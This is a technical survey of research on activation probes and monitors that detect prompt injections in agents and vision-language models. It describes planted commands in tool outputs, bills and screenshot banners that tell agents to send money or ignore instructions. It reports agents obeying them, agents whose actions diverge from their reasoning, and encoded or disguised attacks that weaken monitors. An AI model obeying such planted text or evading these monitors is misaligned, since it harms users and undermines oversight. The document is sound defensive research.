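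These layers are only a rough guide. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the most sensitive layer shifted to layer 30 on one other dataset and layer 4 on another. In InternVL, a similar deletion lowered accuracy on spatial questions from 69% to 25%, so it damaged much more than reading. The format may matter less at the last token. In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, a 2026 comparison of text and image inputs, the answer became Qwen2.5-VL-3B's top prediction at around layer 32 whether the facts came as text or as an image. The layer sweep should therefore include both formats and report results separately for image tokens and the last token.

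Some evidence suggests that probes can work on both text and images. Liu, Xu and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish command runs from neutral runs in both formats. *PVDetector* (2026), which checks an agent's activations for violations of its permitted purpose, missed none of the malicious commands embedded in images on two models. A miss rate of zero is only impressive if false alarms are also rare, so the test needs harmless pages with ordinary instructions, such as forms and recipes. The training pages should also vary in font size and resolution, since both strongly affect whether the model follows a command.

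### Reading the vision encoder

Because the command spreads inside the encoder, a monitor could detect it there, before the language model starts. The best evidence on where written words appear comes from CLIP, whose encoder many vision-language models use. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote a wrong object name on each picture. They then trained one set of linear probes to identify the object and another to identify the written word, both from CLIP's class token, a summary vector for the whole picture.

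In CLIP's image encoder, information about the object built up gradually over the layers. The written word was hardly readable in the early layers, but probe accuracy rose abruptly in the second half and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model size tested. A few attention heads, at most about a tenth of the total, carried information about the word to the class token. With these heads switched off, written names misled CLIP far less often, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. A probe for written content should therefore read the encoder's later layers.

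The output of such heads can also serve as a simple alarm. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, measured the length φ of the vector that a text-reading head adds to the class token. They compared it with the head's mean μ and standard deviation σ on pictures without text:

z = (φ − μ) / σ.

A high z suggests that the picture contains writing. Liu, Ye and colleagues used z to decide when to suppress the head, but a monitor could use it without changing the model. This would suit photos where text is unexpected, such as those from a robot's camera. It would be useless for documents and agents' screenshots, which normally contain text.

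The monitor needs a trained probe to find a command among other text. CLIP's class token may be the wrong input for the probe, because models such as LLaVA-1.5 use the individual patch vectors instead. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) detects malicious image prompts partly from the encoder's hidden states, using only a few malicious examples. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) compares each image token with the matching token from a cleaned copy of the picture and pulls back those that have shifted unusually far. On a navigation task, this cut attack success from 34.6% to 7.6% in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The method needs software that can first remove the suspicious text, which is hard when the rest of the page is also text.

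Neither an encoder probe nor a probe on image tokens that come before the prompt can take the user's wishes into account. In the experiments with Qwen and Gemini, the same command on a page could be forbidden or permitted, depending on the user's message. An operator who wants to let permitted instructions through has to combine the encoder probe's score with a reading at the last input token.

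## Monitoring tool outputs read by an agent

An agent repeatedly calls a tool, such as an email search, reads the result and decides on its next call. A planted instruction enters the context in one of these results, after the user's request, so a monitor that checks only the request can't detect it.

An injected instruction can look harmless. "Send this link to Alice" is an ordinary request when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a web page. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) argue in *Get my drift?* that a system has malfunctioned whenever it follows an instruction found in outside data, even a harmless one. They compare this to the rule in some operating systems that memory can be writable or executable, but never both. A monitor for agents therefore has to detect whether an instruction lacks authority, which depends on the whole conversation.

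Text planted in a tool output stays in the context and can influence a call several turns later. An alarm raised after that call has sent an email or money is too late to prevent the harm. The natural place to read activations is the pre-action token, the last input token before the model begins its next turn. The activations there can contain information about the user's request, the tool result and any conflict between them before the model acts on them.

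### Probing for an injection in the latest tool result

In August 2026, Dong and colleagues tested readings at this point on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with simulated tools. Combining the four task suites with six attack templates and four system prompts gave 92 usable settings. In AgentDojo, the attack is in a data field, such as the body of an email, and the agent sees the attack only if it calls a tool that reads that field.

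Each agent turn was one example. The researchers trained probes on eight settings to detect an injection in the latest tool result. They then tested the probes on 16 other settings that shared no task suite, attack template or system prompt with the first eight.

| Model | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 0.979 |
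| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 0.948 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 0.976 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92 of 93 | 0.960 |

(For Kimi-K3, the paper gives 0.977 in its main text and 0.960 in its appendix.)

No single relative depth works for all eight models. The researchers picked each layer by its score on the 16 test settings, so the scores may be inflated. The inflation can't be large in Qwen3-8B, where the average over all layers was 0.948 and the best layer scored 0.976 at one position near the start of the turn. In Qwen3.5-9B the average was 0.718 and the best layer scored 0.926, so a layer chosen on other data might do much worse.

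Two of the four new attack templates also share most of their wording with a template in the training set, a signed message that asks the agent to do something else first. Results on the new templates are therefore weaker evidence of transfer than those on two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, where the Qwen3-8B probes reached 0.965 without retraining.

Dong and colleagues then compared reading positions within a turn in two of the models. The table gives the best layer's AUROC on the test settings.

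| Reading position | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Four tokens around the start of the turn | 0.973–0.980 | 0.925–0.944 |
| After the written reasoning | 0.935 | 0.837 |
| After the tool call | 0.794 | 0.712 |

After the tool call, the probes for Qwen3.5-9B still reached up to 0.956 on their training data, but what they learned didn't carry over to new tasks. One likely reason is that the model's state at that point mostly reflects the call it has just written, which differs from task to task. The comparison used labels for whether an injection was present, so it doesn't show whether a probe trained to recognise calls that serve the attacker would do better there.

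In Qwen3.5-9B, probes trained at one of the four neighbouring tokens often did worse at another, so a monitor has to read exactly the token it was trained on. This takes some care with Gemma-4-31B, because its chat template ends differently after a tool result than after other messages.

An injection also seems to become harder to detect from the pre-action token as the run continues, even though the injected text stays in the context. On Qwen3-8B, probes scored between 0.959 and 0.976 across test sets when detecting an injection in the latest tool result, but between 0.874 and 0.932 when detecting one anywhere earlier in the context. The monitor should therefore run after every tool result, and the software should keep any alarm active for the rest of the run.

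Training such a probe takes little data. With 256 examples, a probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.909. The full Qwen3-8B probe worked about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes did. A company that builds on a closed model could therefore run a small open model alongside it as a detector, though it would have to process everything twice.

### Encoding an injection without resisting it

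Qwen3-8B followed 24% of the injections it encountered as an agent, although a probe could detect them almost perfectly. To study what happens between detection and action, Dong and colleagues took 634 turns that the probe had correctly flagged and had GPT-5.4 assess the model's written reasoning and next action. In 31% of these turns, the reasoning didn't address the risk. In 47%, it recognised the risk, but the model didn't defend itself in that turn. In the remaining 22%, the model rejected the instruction and acted safely.

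The researchers describe this as a gap between knowledge and action. They found the signal even in versions of two models without instruction tuning, where probes scored 0.964 and 0.945. They suggest that later training fails to connect the signal to safe behaviour.

Calling this "knowledge" may be too strong, because a probe that detects any instruction in a tool result would score well on this test without detecting a threat. Dong and colleagues examined this by having each model choose between pairs of opposite statements about its situation and comparing the answers with the probe's scores. In Qwen3-8B, the statement that best matched the probe's scores was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. The statement that a risk of prompt injection was present wasn't the best match in any of the eight models. So some models may represent the instruction without representing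 that it lacks authority, which would leave less of a gap to explain.

In the three models that resisted attacks best, the closest statement was about injected instructions influencing the model's own plans. With only eight models, this pattern is worth investigating but not established.

The probe can trigger a defence, whatever it is detecting. When its score exceeded 0.5, the software started the model's reasoning with a few sentences warning that the tool content might contain an injected task. It did the same for the next three turns. The table compares this with giving the warning at every turn. Attack success was measured in the hardest settings, and the other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

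| Warning | Qwen3-8B: attacks | Qwen3-8B: tasks | Qwen3.5-27B: attacks | Qwen3.5-27B: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 47.2% | 65.6% | 34.6% | 92.4% |
| Every turn | 3.6% | 54.3% | 0.0% | 82.4% |
| After an alarm | 2.9% | 69.1% | 0.0% | 89.7% |

The warning stops the attacks, and the probe limits how much the warning disrupts ordinary work. The remaining failures show that a model's actions can differ from its written reasoning. In one run, the model correctly worked out which Paris restaurant to recommend, then called the email tool to write to the attacker's address.

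### Presence, success and wrong calls

An operator may want alarms only for injections that the agent is about to follow, since blocking the others interrupts useful work. That requires a probe trained on a different label. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, compute one number for each attention head from the last input token's attention:

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data),

where S_ins is the share of attention that goes to the developer's instructions and S_data the share that goes to outside data. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A head that gives 10% of its attention to the instructions, 40% to the data and the rest to template markers has ρ = 0.2. From these numbers, one probe predicts whether an injection is present and another whether the model will follow it. The system refuses only if both raise an alarm.

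*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* reports that a probe for the presence of injections detected them with an AUROC of 1.000, but its score separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained to predict attack success reached 0.953.

The same paper tested several detectors on its own attacks. Its version of the probe by Dong and colleagues distinguished attacks from harmless prompts at only 0.836 on a Qwen model and 0.683 on a Gemma model. These were single prompts with pasted content, not agent runs, which may explain part of the drop. The comparison between probes is more informative:

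| Detector | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe by Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Both detectors read a state at the end of the input, yet one was better at detecting successful attacks and the other at detecting failed ones. Token position therefore doesn't determine what a probe detects. The difference may partly come from the attacks' wording, because the researchers had strengthened some of the successful attacks with a fixed recipe.

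Predicting a wrong tool call is a different task from detecting that an attack is present or has succeeded. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes at the pre-action token to predict incorrect calls, using only runs without attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.431, worse than guessing, when an attack tried to override the system prompt. The model's average uncertainty about the tokens of its tool call was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.758. The probes read only the last layer, and there were about 1,000 training records for three models, so the result is weak evidence against using the pre-action token. It does show that a probe trained on attack-free runs can fail completely under attack.

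### When source role affects the choice of tool

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues studied the depth at which source role, their term for the difference between an instruction and data, begins to affect what an agent does. Their probes could detect source role without help from formatting. In an easier test with new prompt templates, a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B was already perfect at layer 4 of 28.

Their full-state patches, however, flipped the choice between two tools only from layer 18. To see how much of this effect lay along the direction for source role, they computed

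d = (mean state for instructions − mean state for data), scaled to length 1,

and replaced only the part of the state h that lies along d with the matching part of the donor's state h_D:

h′ = h + (d · (h_D − h)) d.

A control experiment replaced everything except that part. Each pair of prompts consisted of a question about the weather and a request for a calculation.

| Layer | Flips: part along d | Flips: everything else |
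|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 98% | 7% |

Source role is therefore readable many layers before edits along its direction change the choice of tool. It is less clear what those edits change, because both prompts in a pair are genuine user requests and differ in the tool they need, not in source role. If a single direction carries most of the difference between them, it probably also represents something about the upcoming output. The experiment shows that late states along d influence the choice, but not that the model chooses a tool by judging who gave the command.

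A test on agent runs adds to this doubt. In AgentDojo's messaging tasks, attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time without an edit and 33.8% of the time with an edit along d. Editing along a direction computed from runs in which the agent had obeyed or resisted an attack lowered the success rate to 21.2%.

### Editing the planted text or the pre-action token

Yu and colleagues used this second kind of direction to compare positions. The edit was

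h ← h − λ · max(0, h · d − μ) d,

where μ is the average of h · d on harmless prompts. If h · d is 5 and μ is 3, an edit with λ = 1 brings it down to 3. In their larger AgentDojo tests, they used λ = 32, which would take it to −59. This is a hard push in the opposite direction, and it does far more than remove the signal.

The table gives the results at layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B for 96 runs, in which attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time without an edit.

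| Position | Probe AUROC | Attack success after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-action token | 0.972 | 31.3% |
| Planted text | 0.842 | 28.1% |
| Random token | 0.504 | 83.3% |

Probes worked best at the pre-action token, while edits worked about equally well there and at the planted text. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The AUROC of 0.972 matches the paper's figure elsewhere for reading source role at this layer, so the column probably measures how well a probe reads source role, which is not quite the same as detecting attacks.

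The random token is a weaker control than it seems, because the formula changes a state only if h · d is above the harmless average, so the edit may have done nothing at many random tokens. The size of the effect also varies between sets of runs. In the 240 messaging runs, where far fewer attacks succeeded to begin with, the edit prevented about two fifths of those successes.

Depth made little difference in short runs but a large one in long runs. The table shows attack success after edits at two layers.

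| Edit | Runs | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position, step 1 | 40 | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| One position, step 2 | 12 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| One position, step 3 or later | 44 | 38.6% | 84.1% |
| Whole tool output, all steps | 96 | 28.1% | 32.3% |

From the third step on, a single-position edit at layer 24 had almost no effect. Editing the whole tool output at that layer still worked, and so did repeating the single-position edit at layers 20 and 22, which brought attack success down to 27.1%.

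In the experiments with one-word answers, changing a keyword's state stopped having an effect once its content had moved to the last token. Here, changing the states of the tool output still had an effect at layer 24 of 28, so their content had not fully moved to the last token, and the model must be reading from them in its last four layers.

The length of the output probably explains much of this, because the model can look up the planted text again for each token of a tool call, for example when copying an email address. Yu and colleagues also found that attention to the markers around the tool output rose from 0.312 at layer 20 to 0.445 at layer 24. Neither observation explains why the single-position edit failed only in longer runs, and the sample of 44 runs is small.

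### Why a failed edit doesn't mean a failed monitor

A monitor can work at a layer where edits fail, because it only has to detect an attack, not change what the agent does. Yu and colleagues measured how well their direction for source role separated attacks the agent obeyed from those it resisted. The AUROC was 0.727 at layer 20 and 0.835 at layer 24, where single edits failed in long runs.

Probes also transferred better than edits. A direction from the messaging tasks barely reduced attack success in the office tasks, from 31.2% to 30.5%, while the probes by Dong and colleagues worked on task suites absent from training. An operator who edits states therefore needs a direction for each kind of source, but may be able to use one probe for several.

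One of the experiments does bear on monitoring. Yu and colleagues disguised their attacks and measured how far apart attacked and harmless states lay along a fixed direction. They give the distance as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this converts to

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For plain attacks, d was 2.85, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98. For attacks encoded in base64 it was 0.99, or 0.76, and for attacks that concealed their meaning it was 0.82, or 0.72. A monitor that relied on this one direction would lose most of its value against such disguises. A probe trained on disguised attacks might do better, since a direction computed from them made the edits considerably more effective.

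### Comparing states before and after a tool result

A single reading at the pre-action token mixes the effect of the tool result with everything else in the conversation. TaskTracker, the detector by Abdelnabi and colleagues, isolates that effect by taking two readings:

Δ(l) = h_after(l) − h_before(l).

Here h_before(l) is the last input token's state at layer l after the model has read only the user's request, and h_after(l) is the state after it has also read the outside text. A linear classifier then labels Δ as clean or poisoned.

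For both readings, the researchers placed the input inside a template that asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. The template resembles the suffix questions used for chat messages and should bring out any new task the model has picked up. They later found that the template may not be necessary.

The classifier was trained on Wikipedia paragraphs with ordinary tasks, such as trivia questions, inserted at the beginning, middle or end. Although the training data included no jailbreaks or malicious requests, the classifier detected inserted jailbreaks, harmful requests and coding tasks with an AUROC above 0.99 on six models. The clean test data included longer texts so that attacks couldn't be identified by length alone.

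Each of these tests had one request followed by one block of text. For longer conversations, the researchers suggest formatting each turn the same way and running the classifier only when new outside data arrives. In an agent, h_before would be the reading just before the latest tool result.

In long runs, an injection from three turns ago is present in both readings, so the subtraction cancels much of its effect. The comparison is therefore suited to catching an injection when it arrives, and an injection missed at that point may not be caught later.

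Legitimate changes of task are harder to handle. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow the instructions in it. The notice should change what the agent does next, so a large Δ would reflect correct behaviour. The training data should include such cases as harmless examples, alongside notices that also contain a planted request.

### Tool text that the model represents as the user's

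A model can follow commands in a tool output even when the software has clearly marked the text as a tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains this by showing that the model's internal states reflect the style of a text more than the tags around it. The model therefore treats a command that sounds like a user's as if it came from the user.

To measure this, they wrapped identical web text in the tags for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They trained linear probes to predict the role from the state at each token. Since the text was the same for every role, only the tags differed between roles. They then wrapped real user messages from 200 conversations in tool tags and ran the probes on them. Across four models, the probes still assigned these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text.

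This "Userness" also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues placed a command to upload a secret file in web pages and introduced it in 212 different ways, some of which declared that the following text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The researchers measured Userness at the command's tokens, before the model had generated anything.

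The evidence that style matters is strong. A related attack added fake reasoning written in the model's own style. Rewording that reasoning in a neutral style while keeping the argument cut attack success from 61% to 10%. The evidence that the measured confusion causes the obedience is weaker, because the experiment changed the text rather than the model's internal state, and rewording can affect a model in several ways.

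This account may be compatible with the finding by Yu and colleagues that models distinguish instructions from data, because the two groups measured different things at different token positions. Ye and colleagues tested, at each token, whose text it appeared to be. Yu and colleagues tested, at the end of the input, whether the user had asked the model to carry out a command or to summarise it. A model could represent a planted sentence as user text while reading it, then represent that nobody had authorised it once the whole context is available.

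For a monitor, Userness has the advantage of pointing to the suspicious passage. Ye and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the tag and the measured role don't match, but they didn't test this. Their results suggest false alarms would be common, because ordinary user messages scored high inside tool tags, and emails and chat messages contain a lot of text in that style. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, an adapted version that measured resemblance to system text rather than user text reached AUROCs of only 0.707 and 0.770. Userness is more promising for ranking passages that another probe has already flagged.

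### A reading schedule for each tool call

No experiment has tested a full schedule of readings, but the results suggest the following order.

1. **Before the tool result arrives**, store a baseline state if the monitor compares states before and after. If the monitor uses a template, run it on a separate branch so that it doesn't affect the agent.
2. **While the model processes the result**, score every token and combine the scores over short windows. This reading locates a suspicious passage, but it shouldn't decide alone, because a command's own tokens can't reflect anything that comes after them.
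3. **At the pre-action token**, run the main probe, at a layer chosen for that model on separate data. If it raises an alarm, hold back any call that sends, pays, deletes or changes something until a slower check has examined the passage from step 2. An added warning, as in the tests by Dong and colleagues, is an alternative where a delay is unacceptable.
4. **After any written reasoning**, take another reading with a probe trained for that position. It is weaker, but the reasoning may have brought the planted task back.
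5. **Once the model has written the call, and before the software runs it**, compare the call itself with the user's request. Probes for the presence of an injection do poorly here, but the recipient and the amount are now plain to see.
6. **Keep the alarm active for later turns**, because the planted text is still in the context and later readings may not show it.

After a run, a detector that reads only the log can help find which steps to undo. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) labels each step as benign, the entry point of an injection, hijacked, or a resisted attack. On synthetic runs, its detector found the exact entry point in 98.7% of successful attacks. The detector needs no access to activations, but it can't block a call because it reads only completed runs.

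This schedule gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. If the probe at step 3 wrongly flags 1% of clean turns and errors are independent, an agent that makes 30 calls has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 1% per run, the false-alarm rate per turn has to be about one in 3,000. The clean turns used to measure this rate should come from every stage of a run, since probes can wrongly flag late turns or official-looking notices as attacks. If a slower check follows each alarm, the acceptable rate depends on how often users will tolerate a pause before the agent acts.

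## Testing whether the monitor detects the content

A probe learns whatever separates its positive training examples from its negative ones. If every attack in the training data comes late in a conversation, a probe that detects late turns will score well on that data and on test data built the same way. In use, it will flag ordinary late turns.

The same flaw can lead a developer to place the monitor at the wrong layer. Suppose a probe at layer 5 can easily read the turn number but can barely detect the planted instruction, while the reverse is true at layer 20. On data where the turn number predicts the label, a sweep might give an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 5 and 0.95 at layer 20. When the harmless inputs come from the same turn as the harmful ones, layer 5 might fall to 0.55 while layer 20 stays at 0.93. A developer who used only the first kind of data would choose layer 5, and collecting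 more of it would not reveal the mistake.

### What a classifier can score without activations

Kale and Vishwanath measured how well such a shortcut performs on the usual test for injection probes. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models. In the usual test, which Dong and colleagues also used, the positives are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore differ in timing and in how much text the agent has just read, as well as in whether that text contains an injection.

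Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers that any log would contain. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects injections. The four position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. Adding the lengths raised the score to the full baseline's level, because an injection makes a tool output longer.

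Testing on unseen tasks doesn't expose the problem, since the shortcut works on those tasks too. The shortcut comes from how AgentDojo places its attacks, and real traffic may not follow the same pattern.

### Clean twins and harmless look-alikes

To remove the shortcut, Kale and Vishwanath compared different texts at the same point in the same task. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file containing the bill. Only the text planted in the bill varies.

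| Test case | What the bill contains | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | a formatted block, signed with the user's name, that requests a transfer to the attacker | yes |
| Plain-text attack | the same request without the block | yes |
| Clean twin | only the ordinary bill | no |
| Look-alike | the same signed block with news of a rescheduled meeting | no |
| Harmless instruction | a request that a human reader bring a laptop to a workshop | no |

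The baseline fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins. It stayed above 0.5 because the injection still adds length. Against look-alikes, which add about as much text, it fell further, to between 0.59 and 0.65.

The standard probes' median AUROC in seen applications fell from 0.99 to 0.87. They had learned something about the injection, but at a threshold of 0.5 they still flagged most clean twins, nearly all look-alikes, and a median of 90% of harmless instructions.

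### Training with matched negatives

A matched negative is a harmless example that has the same position, length or formatting as an attack and differs only in the harmful content. For each attack that used the signed block, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean twin and a look-alike to the training data, along with every moment from runs without attacks. They also included the attackers' requests in plain text as extra positives, so that the block's formatting would no longer predict the label.

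They also used a different classifier from the one in the standard probe, so the table includes a row for that classifier trained on the standard data. All figures are medians over the six models.

| Applications and training | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen: standard probe | 80% | 98% | 98% | 79% |
| Seen: new classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 97% | 91% |
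| Seen: new classifier, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 96% | 95% |
| New: standard probe | 70% | 94% | 95% | 80% |
| New: new classifier, standard data | 39% | 81% | 89% | 69% |
| New: new classifier, matched negatives | 6% | 10% | 58% | 82% |

The last column covers only attacks that the agent carried out. It also uses a stricter threshold than the other columns, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, so the 95% and the 17% were measured at different thresholds. At the stricter threshold, the probe with matched negatives flagged 2% of look-alikes in seen applications, and the standard probe flagged 22%.

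Most of the gain in catching successful attacks in seen applications came from the new classifier. The matched negatives (twins and look-alikes) mainly cut false alarms, and each kind helped most with its own type. In a comparison at a fixed layer, the classifier trained on standard data flagged 57% of twins and 96% of look-alikes. Adding twins alone brought these rates to 22% and 89%, adding look-alikes alone to 37% and 12%, and adding both to 16% and 9%. Clean data helps most when it comes from the same moments as the attacks, since adding as many clean moments from other points in the conversation still left the classifier flagging 45% of twins.

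The remedy works only partly on formats missing from the added negatives. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the probe flagged 49% of them in seen applications, down from 92% with standard data. The obvious next step is to train on look-alikes in every known format. AgentDojo also reuses a single attacker account within each application, so detection in seen applications may depend partly on a familiar bank account number.

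### Weaker detection in new applications

To test on new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested them on the other two. False alarms stayed low, but the probe trained with matched negatives caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the 0.5 threshold. Its scores were lower overall on the new applications, so part of this loss comes from where the threshold was set.

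A better threshold wouldn't recover all of the loss. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, matched negatives raised the share of real attacks caught from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% for Qwen3-8B. They made no difference for gpt-oss-20b and slightly lowered detection for two Nemotron models. For Qwen3.5-9B, they raised detection from 23% to 31%, which is still poor. Training on a third application changed the AUROC by at most 0.04.

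These misses matter less if the operator cares mainly about successful attacks, because in four of the six models the agent obeyed far fewer of the missed attacks than of the detected ones.

### How the better comparison changes the choice of layer

On held-out training tasks, the probes scored close to 1.0 at most layers, so Kale and Vishwanath couldn't identify the best layer from these scores. They chose the layer nearest the middle of the model among those within 0.005 of the top score.

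Comparing attacks with clean twins in new applications separated the layers more clearly. The earliest layers transferred worst. The middle layer was best for Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B. It scored 0.04 below the best layer for the Nemotron models and 0.08 below for Qwen3.5-9B, which did best at fairly early layers.

For the first three of these models, Dong and colleagues found that the best layers were all in the last fifth of the network. The two studies differ in their data and training, so the shortcut may not fully explain the difference. Still, a developer who switched from one comparison to the other would have moved the monitor by at least a third of the network's depth. Kale and Vishwanath always read the last token before the agent's reply, so their results don't show whether the best position would change too.

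### Banners on a computer-use agent's screen

A shortcut can be just as strong in images. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks. At one step of each run, they drew a yellow banner on the screenshot containing a malicious command, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions and click "Send". They trained a linear probe on activations from six points in the model and five kinds of token position. The probe separated the steps with a banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

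They then changed the banner's content, keeping its place, font and colour, and applied the same probe without retraining.

| Banner | Against clean steps | Malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious command | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Plain rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe reacted to scrambled text as strongly as to a command, so its score of 0.998 is not evidence that it detects malicious instructions. It also wasn't just detecting a yellow rectangle. It scored the malicious banner above the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, so it may respond partly to meaning. But the scrambled banners kept the attack's characters and punctuation, so the probe may have learned to detect those, or just dense text.

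The test set had only 20 runs, with one attack in each, and only five different harmless instructions. The 95% interval for the comparison with scrambled text is 0.33 to 0.65, so the probe may still have a moderate ability to tell the two apart. The experiment found a fault in the training data, but Li and colleagues didn't retrain the probe with harmless banners among its negatives, so it doesn't show whether the activations contain enough information for a better probe.

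For commands hidden in a page's code or in a tool output, the probe reached only 0.705 and 0.771, while a baseline of four numbers reached 1.000. The baseline's perfect score was guaranteed because one of its numbers was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. A monitor in operation has no clean version to compare with. The seven statistics of Kale and Vishwanath are a fairer baseline because a live system has all of them.

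In a more informative check, Li and colleagues compared these text attacks with harmless additions of roughly the same length. The probes tended to score the harmless text higher, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362.

### Step 1: split by attack family and application

Avoiding these traps starts with how the data is split into training and test sets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. With the usual random split, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

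Eleven of the datasets each contained only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising the dataset was enough to predict the label. A classifier identified the dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, and none closed the gap.

An agent's monitor needs three test sets: one where only the attack family is new, one where only the application is new, and one where both are new. The same clean moment can be paired with several attacks, so it has to be on the same side of the train-test split as all of them. Kale and Vishwanath dropped test attacks that were paired with the same clean moment as a training attack.

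### Step 2: fit baselines without activations

The baselines should use everything a live system would know without reading the model's activations, including position, lengths and the words. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier based on word counts separated harmful from harmless requests with an accuracy of 84% to 100%. Probes scored above 98% on the same data, which means that vocabulary alone can achieve much of that accuracy.

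A text classifier based on word counts can pass even a test with matched negatives. Kale and Vishwanath trained one on the latest tool output, and it distinguished real attacks from matched clean versions at least as well as their probe did, presumably because AgentDojo's attacks share so much wording. The probe caught more plain-text attacks, though, and its threshold carried over better to new applications. With thresholds from the training applications, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications and the text classifier caught 38%. When thresholds were set on the new application's own traffic, the text classifier did better, catching 87% to the probe's 74%.

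A probe that doesn't beat the best baseline on the same split may still be worth running because it takes so little compute. But its score isn't evidence that it has found anything in the activations beyond what the text and the log already show.

### Step 3: add matched negatives

Matched negatives belong in both the training and the test data, with different wording in each. How to make them depends on the input.

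*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a way to label tool outputs that takes little compute. Agent benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model, once in a clean environment and once with attacks planted, and labelled an output from the second run as injected if it differed from the clean version.

Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful words in requests and keep the rest of each sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained without such examples flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When the researchers changed the phrasing of the rewrites, the probes correctly classified most of them as harmless, which suggests the probes had learned the phrasing of typical harmful requests.

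A monitor meant to detect injections that the agent is about to follow needs negative examples in which the agent ignored an injection. *The Agent Knew* (2026) used such examples on AgentDojo. Its detector separated calls that served the attacker from calls made after the agent had seen an injection but not followed it, with an AUROC of 0.97 on Gemma-4 and 0.94 on gpt-oss.

The same approach works for other kinds of probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used data in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one dataset, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Each of eight earlier lie detectors failed at least one of three such tests.

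### Step 4: rerun the layer and position sweep

The developer can now repeat the sweep, scoring each layer and position by how well it separates attacks from matched negatives in unseen families and applications. The new ranking may differ from the earlier one. Li and colleagues compared token positions for their banner probe and found AUROCs between 0.968 and 0.999 at four of them. But their negatives were screenshots without banners, so their comparison ranks positions by how well they reveal any banner with text.

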